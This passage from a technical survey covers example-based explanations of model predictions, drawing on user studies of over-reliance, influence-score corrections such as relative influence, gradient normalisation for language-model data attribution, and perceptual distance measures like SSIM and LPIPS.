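A larger study the following year, *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022), gave more reason for caution. It had 709 usable participants, about 60 for each type of explanation on each dataset. They judged predictions for ImageNet photographs and a dataset of 200 bird species, and half of those predictions were wrong.

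One of their classifiers found the 20 training images with the closest embeddings to the query and predicted the most common label among them. Its explanation showed up to five of those images, all with the predicted label. Two other classifiers took the 50 closest images and reordered them by comparing small patches of each image with patches of the query. Their explanations also had boxes around the five best-matching pairs of patches to show which parts the classifier had compared. Another group of participants saw only the label and confidence of an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier. The table gives the results on birds for three of the groups, including only the better of the two patch methods, CHM-Corr. The acceptance figure for plain neighbours follows from the other two figures in its row.

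| Explanation | Overall accuracy | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 89.9% | 41.2% |
| Plain nearest neighbours | 64.8% | 96.3% | 33.2% |
| Neighbours with matching patches (CHM-Corr) | 69.7% | 86.0% | 53.5% |

The most important difference between the two methods is in the kind of mistakes people made, which overall accuracy doesn't measure. Plain neighbours made people more likely to accept any prediction, right or wrong, so people missed two thirds of the errors. The patch explanations helped people catch errors but also led them to reject more correct predictions. Where accepting a wrong prediction is especially harmful, as in medical diagnosis, the methods differ by far more than the five-point gap in overall accuracy.

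The plain neighbours misled people even though they had determined the prediction. Faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects what determined the model's output, is therefore not enough to prevent over-reliance. But the explanation was also incomplete. People never saw any of the 20 neighbours that had a different label, which would have been evidence against the prediction, although the confidence figure reflected how many there were. Su and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off. An explanation that includes every example the model used may be too long to read, while a short selection leaves out part of the reason for the prediction.

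Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen suggest two further reasons. First, the nearest whole images resemble the query by design, whether or not the prediction is right, and they were less varied than the images that the patch methods chose. Second, some of the boxes fell on uninformative background, which may have made people doubt the classifier. These are hypotheses, and the experiment did not isolate either one.

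On ImageNet, the group without explanations did best, with 81.6%, compared with 75.8% for the group shown plain neighbours and 77.2% and 78.9% for the groups shown the two patch methods. This appears to contradict the 2021 study, in which neighbours helped on ImageNet. However, the 2021 study used one classifier throughout, while here each group judged a different classifier's predictions on different photographs, so some of the gap between groups may come from the photographs.

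Other experiments also produced conflicting results on over-reliance. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports two experiments with 349 people in total, in which those who saw similar examples rated a classifier's mistakes as more correct. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), it was feature-based explanations that increased over-reliance, and people made better decisions with examples. So whether examples encourage over-reliance seems to depend on the task and on which examples people see.

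The most recent of these experiments, *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025), directly compares two ways of choosing examples. In it, 98 English speakers each judged 36 predictions, half of them wrong, about handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Each prediction came with three training images as its explanation. One group saw the query's nearest neighbours, and the other saw images typical of the predicted class. The paper's method finds these typical images by comparing important regions of each training image with an average-looking version of the digit, made by taking the median of each pixel.

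People did better with typical images than with nearest neighbours, even though the typical images were farther from the query, at an average distance of 6.87 against 4.92. The group shown typical images rated wrong predictions as less correct, 2.49 against 2.83 on a five-point scale, and rated correct predictions about the same. They judged 70% of predictions accurately, compared with 65% for the other group, and took about 13 seconds per prediction instead of 16. The participants did not know what the digits should look like, and a typical example gave them a standard to compare the query with, whereas a nearest neighbour of a badly written digit may be badly written too.

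Ford and Keane's ranking formula, as written, does not include the query, so it would choose the same three images for every query with the same predicted class. A repeated example can therefore still be useful as a reference if it is typical, but not if it is an outlier. However, a typical image reveals little about why the model made a particular prediction, and the study used only clean, centred digits. Participants did not find the typical images more helpful or trust the system more, so asking people which examples they prefer would have missed the improvement.

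### Different grounds for similarity

A person and a model can find the same two images alike for different reasons. In one case from the 2022 study, the plain-neighbour classifier labelled a photograph of an ibex "parachute" because its background of clouds and blue sky resembled that of parachute scenes. This mistake is easy to spot because the neighbours show parachutes. It would be much harder to spot if the neighbours showed another kind of goat against the same sky, because a reader would assume that the classifier had compared the animals.

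Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen also tested whether their patch method relied on the features that bird experts use. They replaced its five automatically chosen patches with five body parts that identification guides recommend, such as the beak and tail. Accuracy fell from 83.3% to about 81.5%, and using 15 body parts raised it only to 82.3%. The patches that work best for a classifier are evidently not always the ones a person would look at.

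In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) measured how much this mismatch harms people's decisions. They trained one network only to classify images, and a second both to classify them and to reproduce people's judgements of which of two images looks more like a third. For each query image, they used each network's embeddings to find the closest training image in each of two classes. Participants saw these two images but not the network's prediction, and chose the query's class themselves. A control group saw a random image from each class.

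| Source of the examples | Butterflies or moths | Chest X-rays, normal or pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained only to classify | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random images | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Network also trained on human judgements | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The network trained only to classify was about 97% accurate on both tasks. But its nearest neighbours helped people less than random images did on butterflies, and no more than random images on X-rays. People seem to have chosen whichever image looked more like the query, and the neighbours selected by the classifier's distance measure led them to the wrong one. This is some of the best evidence that people draw conclusions from visual resemblance even when the examples don't support those conclusions. An influential outlier might mislead them in the same way.

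The benefit of the human judgements is harder to explain. Liu and colleagues asked people which network's example from the predicted class looked more like the butterfly or moth in question, and people chose the second network's example only 53% of the time. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from better examples of the other class, which that comparison left out. The study measured how well people classified images, so it does not show whether they understood the network better.

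Examples chosen by human judgements of similarity help when people notice the features that matter for the task, and can hurt when they don't. Liu and colleagues simulated observers classifying drawings of two fictional insects that differ in head and body size, while tail length and texture are irrelevant. The observers gave these features different weights. One network was trained only on the observers' similarity judgements, and another only to classify the insects. For an observer who looked only at tail and texture, examples from the similarity network led to 56.8% correct answers, compared with 75.3% for the classification network. For an observer who weighted all four features equally, and whose own sense of similarity was enough to classify every insect, the similarity network did better, with 100% compared with 92.9%.

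Liu and colleagues warn that if one model makes the prediction and another, fitted to human perception, chooses the examples, the result "becomes persuasion rather than justification". They trained a single network for both purposes, but this is not an option when the model to be explained is already in use. The warning applies in part to a nearest-neighbour filter, which keeps only the training examples closest to the query and then chooses the influential ones among them. If the filter uses a perceptual distance, a computed estimate of how different two inputs seem to people, the explained model does not affect which examples pass, and its influence scores only rank those that remain.

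### Trust and the missing comparison

Some studies have measured how people feel about a system instead of how well they judge its output. In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) tested two kinds of examples on 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website that tries to recognise people's sketches. When it failed, some users saw typical training sketches of the thing they had meant to draw, and others saw similar sketches of different things. Users who saw typical sketches felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Comparisons with other things did not always improve people's opinion of the system, possibly because they exposed its limits. Exposing those limits may still be useful, since a person deciding when to overrule a system needs to know them.

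*Physiological Indicators for User Trust in Machine Learning with Influence Enhanced Fact-Checking* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2019) is the closest test of influence scores themselves. Its 22 participants, mostly researchers and students, decided whether to replace water pipes that a neural network had predicted would fail. They saw the ten training pipes with the highest influence scores, the ten with the lowest, both sets, or neither. The pipes appeared as lines on a chart of attributes such as age, length and number of past failures. Half the tasks used a model with a stated accuracy of 90%, and the other half used one with a stated accuracy of 55%.

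With the more accurate model, people trusted predictions more after seeing the ten pipes with the highest influence scores than after seeing the ten lowest or none. With the weaker model, the examples made no significant difference. Zhou and colleagues attribute the increase to the similarity between the influential pipes and the pipe being predicted, but they assumed this similarity and did not measure it separately. It is also unclear whether the lowest-scoring pipes were irrelevant. If the scores kept their sign, these pipes would be the strongest opposing examples, which can closely resemble the pipe being predicted. The study measured trust and not correct decisions, so it does not establish whether influential examples helped anyone judge a prediction.

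Literature searches found no experiment that directly compares influential examples with and without filtering for similarity to the query. The user study in *AIDE* concerns that method's way of selecting examples, which the section on filtering describes. Barshan and colleagues report that relative influence, which corrects for an example's effect on the whole model, gives more intuitive examples, but intuitive examples can also make a wrong prediction convincing. *Comparables XAI* (2026) notes that most user research on examples concerns their intuitive appeal, and leaves a comparison of close artificial cases with distant real ones to future work.

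The evidence for filtering is indirect and comes from studies of nearest neighbours and human similarity judgements. A direct test would show different groups of people the same model predictions, with either unfiltered influential examples, filtered ones, nearest neighbours or no examples. It would need to count the wrong predictions people accept separately from the correct ones they reject, because if the model is mostly correct, a filter could raise people's overall accuracy just by making them agree with the model more often.

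## Detecting repeated outliers and correcting the influence score

A developer can check, without recruiting any users, whether a set of explanations keeps returning the same outliers. The check requires a few hundred queries, the training examples returned for each query, and the model's loss on those examples.

### Checks to run on a set of explanations

Suppose there are $m$ queries, and the explanation $E(q)$ of each query $q$ shows $k$ training examples. The simplest check is to count the distinct training examples across all the explanations. Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu (2024), in *Data-Centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, divide this count by the total number of places in the explanations and call the result coverage:

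$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{\left|\bigcup_q E(q)\right|}{mk}.$$

A coverage of 1 means that no training example appears twice. The number of distinct examples can't exceed the size of the training set, so coverage must be below 1 once $mk$ is larger than that. Comparing the coverage of two methods is fair only if they use the same queries and the same $k$.

Coverage does not reveal whether one example or many cause the repetition. In *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues therefore also measure an example's popularity, which is the share of explanations that contain it:

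$$\text{Pop}(z)=\frac{1}{m}\,\bigl|\{q : z\in E(q)\}\bigr| .$$

To compare two explanations, they divide the number of examples that appear in both by the number that appear in either. The average over all pairs of queries is the overlap:

$$\text{Overlap}=\operatorname*{mean}_{q\neq q'}\frac{|E(q)\cap E(q')|}{|E(q)\cup E(q')|}.$$

Suppose four queries have the explanations $\{a,b\}$, $\{a,c\}$, $\{a,b\}$ and $\{d,e\}$. Example $a$ appears in three of the four explanations, so its popularity is 0.75, and the overlap is 0.28. Coverage still looks acceptable at 0.63, because five distinct examples fill the eight places.

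It helps to calculate the overlap separately for queries with the same predicted class. Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, found that the original representer point method selected the same three training images, in the same order, for four different images with the same predicted class. If a method did this in each of ten equally common classes, the overlap would be 1 within each class but only about 0.1 over all pairs, because nine pairs in ten would come from different classes.

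Some repetition is harmless, and the loss of the chosen examples helps to identify it:

$$\text{Mean loss}=\frac{1}{mk}\sum_q\sum_{z\in E(q)}L(z,\hat\theta).$$

For a classifier, the average probability that the model gives to the examples' own labels is easier to interpret than their average loss. Plotting popularity against loss is more informative than either average. For a classifier of dogs and fish, Nematov and colleagues found that examples that appeared in many explanations usually had a high loss. The two most popular images under influence functions, datamodels and TracIn were hard even for a person to classify. A popular example with a low loss is less worrying, since it may just be typical of its class.

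The last check is relevance, the average similarity between a query and its examples:

$$\text{Relevance}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_q\frac{1}{k}\sum_{z\in E(q)}\text{sim}(q,z),$$

where $\text{sim}$ lies between 0 and 1. Nematov and colleagues used the cosine between image embeddings from a pretrained network. Another similarity measure could give a different answer, and none of them can establish that the examples affected the prediction.

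### The question that relative influence asks

Plain influence measures how much the query's loss changes when each training example's weight changes by the same amount, regardless of how much the model changes overall. Barshan and colleagues argue that the same outliers keep appearing because this overall change isn't limited. Their alternative, relative influence, sets the same limit on the total change to the model for every example, then ranks examples by how much they could change the query's loss within that limit.

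Changing the weight of example $z$ by $\epsilon$ moves the parameters by about $-\epsilon H^{-1}g_z$ and changes the query's loss by about $-\epsilon I(z,q)$. If the parameters may move a distance of at most $\delta$, the weight can change by at most $\delta/\|H^{-1}g_z\|$. At that limit, the query's loss changes by $\delta\,|I(z,q)|/\|H^{-1}g_z\|$. Since $\delta$ is the same for every example, it drops out of the ranking and leaves the parameter version of relative influence:

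$$I_\theta(z,q)=\frac{I(z,q)}{\|H^{-1}g_z\|}.$$

The loss version limits the change in the model's losses instead of its parameters. It applies to models whose loss is the negative logarithm of a predicted probability, and uses the Fisher information matrix $F$ in place of the Hessian. $F$ is the average of $g\,g^\top$ over the training inputs, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. The loss on some other example with gradient $g$ changes by about $-\epsilon\,g^\top F^{-1}g_z$. Squaring this and averaging gives

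$$\epsilon^2\,g_z^\top F^{-1}F\,F^{-1}g_z=\epsilon^2\,g_z^\top F^{-1}g_z=\epsilon^2\,I(z,z).$$

The limit on the weight change is then $\delta/\sqrt{I(z,z)}$, and the score becomes

$$I_\ell(z,q)=\frac{I(z,q)}{\sqrt{I(z,z)}}.$$

The quantity $I(z,z)$ is the influence of an example $z$ on its own loss. An example that strongly affects its own loss tends to affect the losses of many others, so $I(z,z)$ serves as a measure of global influence.

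For a given query, plain influence is proportional to $\|v_z\|\cos\alpha$, the projection of the parameter change $v_z=H^{-1}g_z$ onto the query's gradient, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two. Dividing by $\|v_z\|$ leaves the cosine, so only the angle affects the ranking. The loss version is also a cosine, but with directions weighted by $F^{-1}$.

In the earlier example with two gradients, the Hessian is the identity, so both versions divide by the gradient's length. For query $(1,0)$, the outlier's score falls from 6 to 0.6, while the typical example's rises from 0.9 to about 0.99 and now ranks first. For query $(0,1)$, the outlier scores 0.8 and the typical example 0.11, so the outlier still ranks first. The correction removes the advantage of a long gradient, but an outlier whose gradient points in the query's direction stays on the list.

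The two versions differ when the curvature is uneven. With a curvature of 0.01 along the second axis, the typical example's parameter change is $(0.9,10)$, with a length of about 10.04, but the square root of the example's self-influence is only 1.35. The loss version penalises this example much less, because a long move in a nearly flat direction hardly affects the losses.

Dividing also changes what the score means. Plain influence estimates the effect of removing an example, with the same change in weight whichever example is removed. Relative influence limits the parameter change instead, so the typical example's weight can change 11 times as much as the outlier's. It would therefore be wrong to present the examples with the highest relative influence as the ones whose removal would change the prediction most.

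The correction also takes more computation. Koh and Liang's shortcut requires only one product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient per query, but the denominator requires a separate calculation for every training example. Barshan and colleagues calculate all the denominators in advance so that they can reuse them for every query. They do this with a block-diagonal approximation, which ignores the curvature between different blocks of parameters.

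### Experiments with relative influence

Barshan and colleagues first illustrate the correction with a linear classifier on points in a plane. Under plain influence, one outlier was the most influential example for every query in a large region, and one of five other high-loss points was the most influential everywhere else. Under relative influence, the outlier's region shrank, and the most influential example elsewhere was one of 65 other points.

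They then found the top supporting example for each of 10,000 queries, using a logistic regression on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The table gives the number of distinct examples and the average probability that the model gave to their labels.

| Score | Distinct, MNIST | Probability, MNIST | Distinct, CIFAR-10 | Probability, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain influence | 2,704 | 0.17 | 2,279 | 0.43 |
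| Relative influence, parameter version | 8,582 | 0.93 | 8,264 | 0.92 |
| Relative influence, loss version | 8,776 | 0.94 | 8,336 | 0.93 |

With five examples per query on CIFAR-10, the parameter version of relative influence raised the number of distinct examples from 4,869 to 26,381, and coverage from 0.10 to 0.53. Repetition fell sharply, but these counts don't measure whether the new examples were relevant. Choosing one CIFAR-10 training image at random for each query would give about 9,060 distinct images, more than either version of relative influence gives with one example per query.

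The evidence that the examples are relevant comes mostly from inspecting them. The CIFAR-10 network mistook a red truck for a car, and relative influence returned red cars of similar shape and shade, which suggests a reason for the mistake. The model labelled another image "bird" but also gave "plane" a high probability. Barshan and colleagues retrieved the top examples for each label, and comparing them suggested that "plane" was the better answer, an error that the examples for "bird" alone could not have exposed.

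A third model classified 20,000 surnames into 18 languages. For the Russian name Vasyukov, plain influence returned Russian names that the model had mistaken for Japanese, such as Tokovoi, Nasikan and Bakai. Relative influence returned Gasyukov, Tsayukov, Tzarakov, Tzayukov, Haryukov and Tsarakov, which all end in "kov" like the query, so a reader can see the pattern at once. But Tsayukov and Tzayukov are spelling variants of one name, as are Tzarakov and Tsarakov, so the six examples give little more information than four. The scores used only the last layer's parameters, and this is a single case.

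Barshan and colleagues returned to the logistic regression on MNIST to measure the actual effect of the chosen examples. For each of 100 random queries, they deleted the top example under each score and retrained with the same random seed. The last column gives the square root of the summed squared changes in loss over the whole training set.

| Deleted example | Rise in the query's loss | Change in parameters | Change in training losses |
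|---|---|---|---|
| Plain influence | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| Relative influence, parameter version | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| Relative influence, loss version | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

The examples with the highest relative influence had about 80% of the effect on the query and less than a tenth of the effect on other losses. The reduction in the effect on other losses is far larger than the margin of error. The figures for the query's loss are less certain, with standard errors of 0.0023 to 0.0028. The parameter version's gaps of 0.0022 from plain influence and 0.0036 over the nearest neighbour could easily be due to chance. A paired comparison on the same queries might distinguish the methods better, but the paper doesn't include one. It also doesn't repeat the retraining on the convolutional network, where influence estimates are less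 reliable.

On CIFAR-10, the lists from relative influence shared only 2.6–5.6% of their examples with the nearest neighbours by pixel distance, so the method is not just a nearest-neighbour search. The overlap on MNIST was 26–35%, and both figures are well above those for plain influence. In the two CIFAR-10 cases that Barshan and colleagues display, the pixel neighbours had similar colours and layout to the query but showed different kinds of things, while relative influence returned images of the right class. A small overlap with pixel neighbours therefore does not mean that the examples look unlike the query.

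### The planted-rule test

A more natural-looking list may leave out the examples that taught the model its behaviour. Nematov and colleagues tested this by planting known rules in a set of text messages labelled as spam or not spam:

- Every message in French is spam.
- Every message with a length under 30 and a question mark is spam.
- Every message with four digits in a row is not spam.

They checked that the model had learned the rules. Its accuracy on test messages covered by each rule was 83%, 85% and 92%.

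Some training messages follow a rule, and others meet its condition but have the opposite label. For the French rule, these would be a French message labelled as spam and a French message labelled as not spam. An explanation should include both kinds, since the followers support the prediction and the breakers work against it. For queries that meet a rule's condition $c$, rule recovery is the average share of examples that also meet it:

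$$\text{Recovery}(c)=\operatorname*{mean}_{q\,:\,c(q)}\frac{|\{z\in E(q): c(z)\}|}{k}.$$

Relevance and overlap were measured on a different task, classifying dogs and fish. The next table gives the results with two examples per explanation, and also gives rule recovery with ten examples.

| Score | Relevance, images | Overlap, images | Rule recovery, text | Rule recovery, text, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
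| Influence function | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Datamodels | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Relative influence | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Relative influence gave the most relevant and least repetitive examples on images, but was by far the worst of the three at recovering the rules in text. TracIn also did poorly, with a recovery of 0.4 at ten examples. Datamodels' examples overlapped only slightly more than those of relative influence, and datamodels recovered the rules almost as well as the influence function. So a method can reduce repetition and still recover the rules, though datamodels require retraining many models, and their examples were hardly more relevant than those of the influence function.

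Nematov and colleagues blame the way relative influence lowers the rank of high-loss examples in favour of ones that the model predicts easily. A planted rule conflicts with the other evidence in a message, so the messages that follow it are ambiguous and have high losses. The few messages that break the rule also have high losses, because the model has learned to predict the other label.

The formula for logistic regression makes the mechanism clearer. Plain influence contains the factor $1-p_z$, where $p_z$ is the probability the model gives to the training example's own label. The square root of self-influence contains the same factor:

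$$\sqrt{I(z,z)}=(1-p_z)\sqrt{x^\top H^{-1}x}.$$

In the loss version of relative influence, the two cancel. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to a rule-breaking message's label and 0.99 to an ordinary message's label. Their factors are 0.9 and 0.01, so plain influence gives the rule-breaking message 90 times the weight, before any difference in content. The division removes this advantage, so the rule-breaking message is ranked on direction alone against every ordinary message that resembles the query in some other way.

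Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) derive this cancellation for any network with a single output in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, and conclude that relative influence does not depend on the training label. But only the size of the prediction error cancels. Its sign remains, so the label still determines whether an example supports or opposes the prediction. In a network with several outputs, the pattern of errors across classes also remains.

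The planted-rule test has two weaknesses. It favors plain influence, because the planted messages are also among those with high losses. A method that returned the same few French messages for every query would score well on French queries. The comparison also combines two datasets and two models, so we can't tell from it how much rule recovery is lost for a given gain in relevance on one task. Still, a fall from 0.76 to 0.20 is too large to ignore. Nematov and colleagues conclude that outliers can help explain predictions for similarly ambiguous queries and should not disappear from those explanations. When the model is unsure about a query, comparing the plain and relative lists is therefore worthwhile before choosing what to show.

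### Crediting reduced uncertainty

A mislabelled example and a rare, correct one can have equally high losses, and plain influence rewards both. Tailor and colleagues propose a score that leaves the size of the error out. They ask how much more uncertain the model's output for the query would be if the training example were missing. To put a number on this uncertainty, they approximate the trained network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance along with each prediction. For one training example, the score is

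$$\frac12\log\left(1+\frac{v_{zq}^2}{v_q\,(\sigma^2-v_z)}\right).$$

Here $v_q$ and $v_z$ are the variances of the predictions for the query and the training example, $v_{zq}$ is their covariance, and $\sigma^2$ is the assumed noise in the labels. The score is high when knowing the output for one input would reveal a lot about the output for the other. The approximation treats classification as regression, where the variances do not depend on the training labels, so a wrong label does not raise the score by differing from the model's prediction.

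The formula resembles relative influence, except that a higher variance $v_z$ raises an example's score instead of lowering it. High-variance examples lie where the rest of the data provides little information, so the score may keep rare examples that relative influence would demote. However, the score has no sign, so it cannot separate supporting examples from opposing ones.

To select several examples, the method picks them one at a time and considers those already on the list. A near copy of the first example adds little information, so it is unlikely to be picked second. This could help with lists like the one for Vasyukov, where two names appeared twice in different spellings.

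Tailor and colleagues tested the score on CIFAR-10 by adding a small grid of black and white pixels to the corner of 1% of the training images and changing those images' labels to the next class. The network learned to make the same mistake on any image with the grid. For each such query, 50 training images were responsible, and the new score ranked all of them in its top 50. An influence function found 5.8% of them, possibly because the network had learned these images so well that their losses were low.

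However, cosine similarity between late-layer embeddings found 98.5%, so a method can do well on this test without a causal score. The comparison also left out relative influence, which would have been the closest competitor. In a separate test, the group deleted the top-ranked images, retrained, and counted how many predictions changed. Their scores did best on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and came close to the strongest existing method on CIFAR-10. On a language task, an influence function did better when they deleted only a few examples.

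### Representer points and Stein kernels

The original representer point method also returns the same training examples for different queries, for a related reason. The weight it gives each training example depends on the derivative of that example's loss, and these weights vary so much that similarity to the query hardly affects how the examples rank. The method also requires retraining the last layer with a penalty on large parameters, and Sui and colleagues found that changing the penalty's strength changed the top examples.

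The correction starts from parameters a small step away from the trained ones and expands the gradient of the loss around that point. This brings the last layer's inverse Hessian into the weights and makes retraining unnecessary. The four images that had all shared the same three examples now had 11 distinct examples across their 12 places. The lists stayed the same when the step size changed by a factor of 20.

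On a set of loan applications, the corrected method explained a low-risk prediction with three low-risk applicants who all had no checking account and the same credit history as the query, while an influence function returned three high-risk applicants. The results on film reviews are less convincing. For a positive review that began with "I", the top example shared that opening word and was labelled positive, but the label looks wrong because the review began "I can tell you just how bad this movie is". The loss derivative is still part of the weight, and on images the method mostly agreed with influence functions, so it fixes the repetition within a class more than the preference for outliers.

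Sarvmaili and colleagues avoid parameter changes altogether. Their score compares how the model's predicted log-probability responds to small changes in the input. Let $s_a$ be the list of these responses for example $a$, together with the model's log-probabilities for each class, and let $k(a,b)$ be an ordinary similarity between two examples. The Stein kernel combines them:

$$\kappa(a,b)=\nabla_a\!\cdot\!\nabla_b k(a,b)+k(a,b)\,s_a^\top s_b+\nabla_a k(a,b)^\top s_b+\nabla_b k(a,b)^\top s_a .$$

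With a common choice of $k$, the first term is larger when the two inputs are close together, and the second is larger when the model responds to them similarly. The method stores one number for each input value plus one for each class. For CIFAR-10 that is 3,082 numbers per training image, compared with about 11 million parameters in the network used.

They tested it by adding slight noise to a training image and using the result as a query, assuming that the original image is the best explanation. Their method returned the original more than 80% of the time, while influence functions, representer points and TracIn did so at most 10% of the time. The older methods had a coverage of only 10–50%. The new method did worse when the query was a mirror image instead, because the raw pixels no longer matched, but the drop was smaller for a variant that used the last layer.

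This test measures resemblance, but an original image with a low loss may have had little effect on the model, in which case a low rank from an influence function would be correct. The Stein kernel also doesn't estimate what would happen without a training example, so it belongs with similarity-based explanations, even though it uses the model's gradients. Sarvmaili and colleagues left relative influence out of their comparison because they saw no fundamental improvement in it. That is hard to reconcile with the experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, in which the number of distinct examples more than tripled.

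### Normalised gradients in language models

Large gradients cause similar trouble in language models. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) repeats a warning from LoGra's developers that a few outlying texts with large gradients can dominate the scores of this influence method for large models. The problem is especially severe because a text's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients.

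Dividing each gradient by its length has become a common remedy. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares raw gradients with gradients scaled to length 1 and with gradients rescaled as the Adam training algorithm would rescale them. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) describes an influence score close to relative influence, in which each gradient is compressed, corrected with the Hessian and then scaled to length 1.

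Scaling a whole document's gradient can't correct the balance between the tokens inside it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trace this problem to the usual loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. Its gradient is

$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

If the model has learned a fact well, $p$ is close to 1 for the token that states it, so that token adds almost nothing to the document's gradient. Most of the gradient comes from less predictable tokens that are unrelated to the query. Dividing the gradient by its length doesn't change these proportions.

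Yu and colleagues removed the factor $1-p$ by taking the gradient of the negative log-odds, the expression in brackets on the right. They also scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all of them. They tested both changes on a model trained on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each answer from. In one setting, with 50 documents per fact and many misleading documents, the plain dot product of gradients recovered 1% of the right documents. Top-token scoring alone raised this to 30%, the log-odds gradient alone raised it to 35%, and both together raised it to 100%. The log-odds gradient also improved the results of retraining tests on a separate dataset, by up to 4.9 times. This matters most because it suggests that the text identified with the log-odds gradient had a real effect on the model.

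Another approach changes the query instead of the training gradients. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gradient of the query's loss with the gradient of a concept inside the model, such as a direction in its internal activity that tracks malicious behaviour. For one query, an answer that encouraged violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws, plain influence returned training texts about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while the concept score returned texts about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Removing the data that the concept score ranked highest and retraining also reduced malicious behaviour more than doing the same with plain influence. But the formula uses the training example's gradient at full length, so this method has no safeguard against an outlier that moves the model a long way.

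Even after normalisation, two examples can have similar gradients for reasons that a reader would consider superficial. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote the questions from each of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true or false, a choice of four letters, and structured data. They then measured the cosine similarity of the gradients in eight language models. After a correction for noise, it was about 0.4 for different subjects in the same type of format and about 0 for the same questions in different types of format.

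Kim and colleagues found the same preference in data that LESS, a method for choosing training examples, had selected for three benchmarks. LESS uses cosines so that long answers do not dominate. In its selection for a multiple-choice benchmark, examples with single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common as in the available data. Matching the format may well help a model do better on such a benchmark, so the scores may still measure influence correctly. But someone who asks why a model answered "B" to a chemistry question could see unrelated questions whose answer is also "B".

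## Choosing a measure of perceptual distance

Normalising an influence score removes the advantage outliers have, but it doesn't measure whether a person would see any connection between a training example and the query. To judge that, a filter also needs a measure of distance between the two inputs. The available measures differ in which images they rate as similar, so the choice of measure largely determines which examples a reader sees.

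The simplest option is pixel distance, which squares the difference at each pixel and adds up the results. Imagine a picture of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, alternating between black (0) and white (1). If the picture shifts sideways by one pixel, it looks the same, but every black pixel has become white and every white one black. The average squared difference is 1, the largest possible. A blank grey picture with the value 0.5 everywhere has an average squared difference of 0.25 from the original, so it is closer to the original in pixel distance than the shifted stripes are.

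Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, point out that barely noticeable shifts and rotations can change pixel distance a lot, for instance on textures. Photographs of fur, grass and fabric have this problem. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, observe the opposite error with blur, which people notice at once but which changes pixel values only a little. A filter that used pixel distance could therefore reject a second photograph of the same dog, taken a moment later, and keep a blurry image with similar colours.

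### SSIM and LPIPS

Structural similarity (SSIM), which Zhou Wang and colleagues introduced in 2004, compares small windows of two images instead of single pixels. For windows $a$ and $b$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, it is

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1}{\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{ab}+c_2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The first fraction compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and the pattern of light and dark. The average over all windows is 1 for identical images.

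SSIM still compares matching positions, so it fails on the striped picture too. After the shift, the covariance is the negative of the variance, so the striped picture scores about −1. The blank grey picture scores about 0 and again looks like the better match. Zhang and colleagues note that SSIM was not designed for large geometric changes. In their tests, it agreed with human judgements 63.1% of the time, no better than pixel distance at 63.2%.

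SSIM is more useful when both images are versions of one picture. *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* (Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues, 2022) used a multi-scale version in an explanation method that alters parts of the query and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. Measuring closeness this way made the explanations for a clean photograph and for a noisy or blurred copy more alike. A filter over a training set has to compare different photographs, which rarely line up as two versions of one picture do.

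Zhang and colleagues proposed learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which compares the internal activations of an image classifier such as AlexNet or VGG. The calculation has five steps:

1. Run both images through the network and record the activations at several layers (five for VGG). Each layer produces a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at each position. Each number belongs to one channel, which responds to a particular learned feature.
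2. Scale the list at each position to length 1, so that only the mix of features counts and not their overall strength.
3. Subtract the two images' lists at the same position, and multiply each channel's difference by a weight.
4. Square the results and add them up over the channels.
5. Average over all positions in the layer, then add up the layers.

In symbols, with $\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}$ for the scaled list at position $(h,w)$ of layer $l$, $H_l$ and $W_l$ for the height and width of the grid, and $w_l$ for the channel weights,

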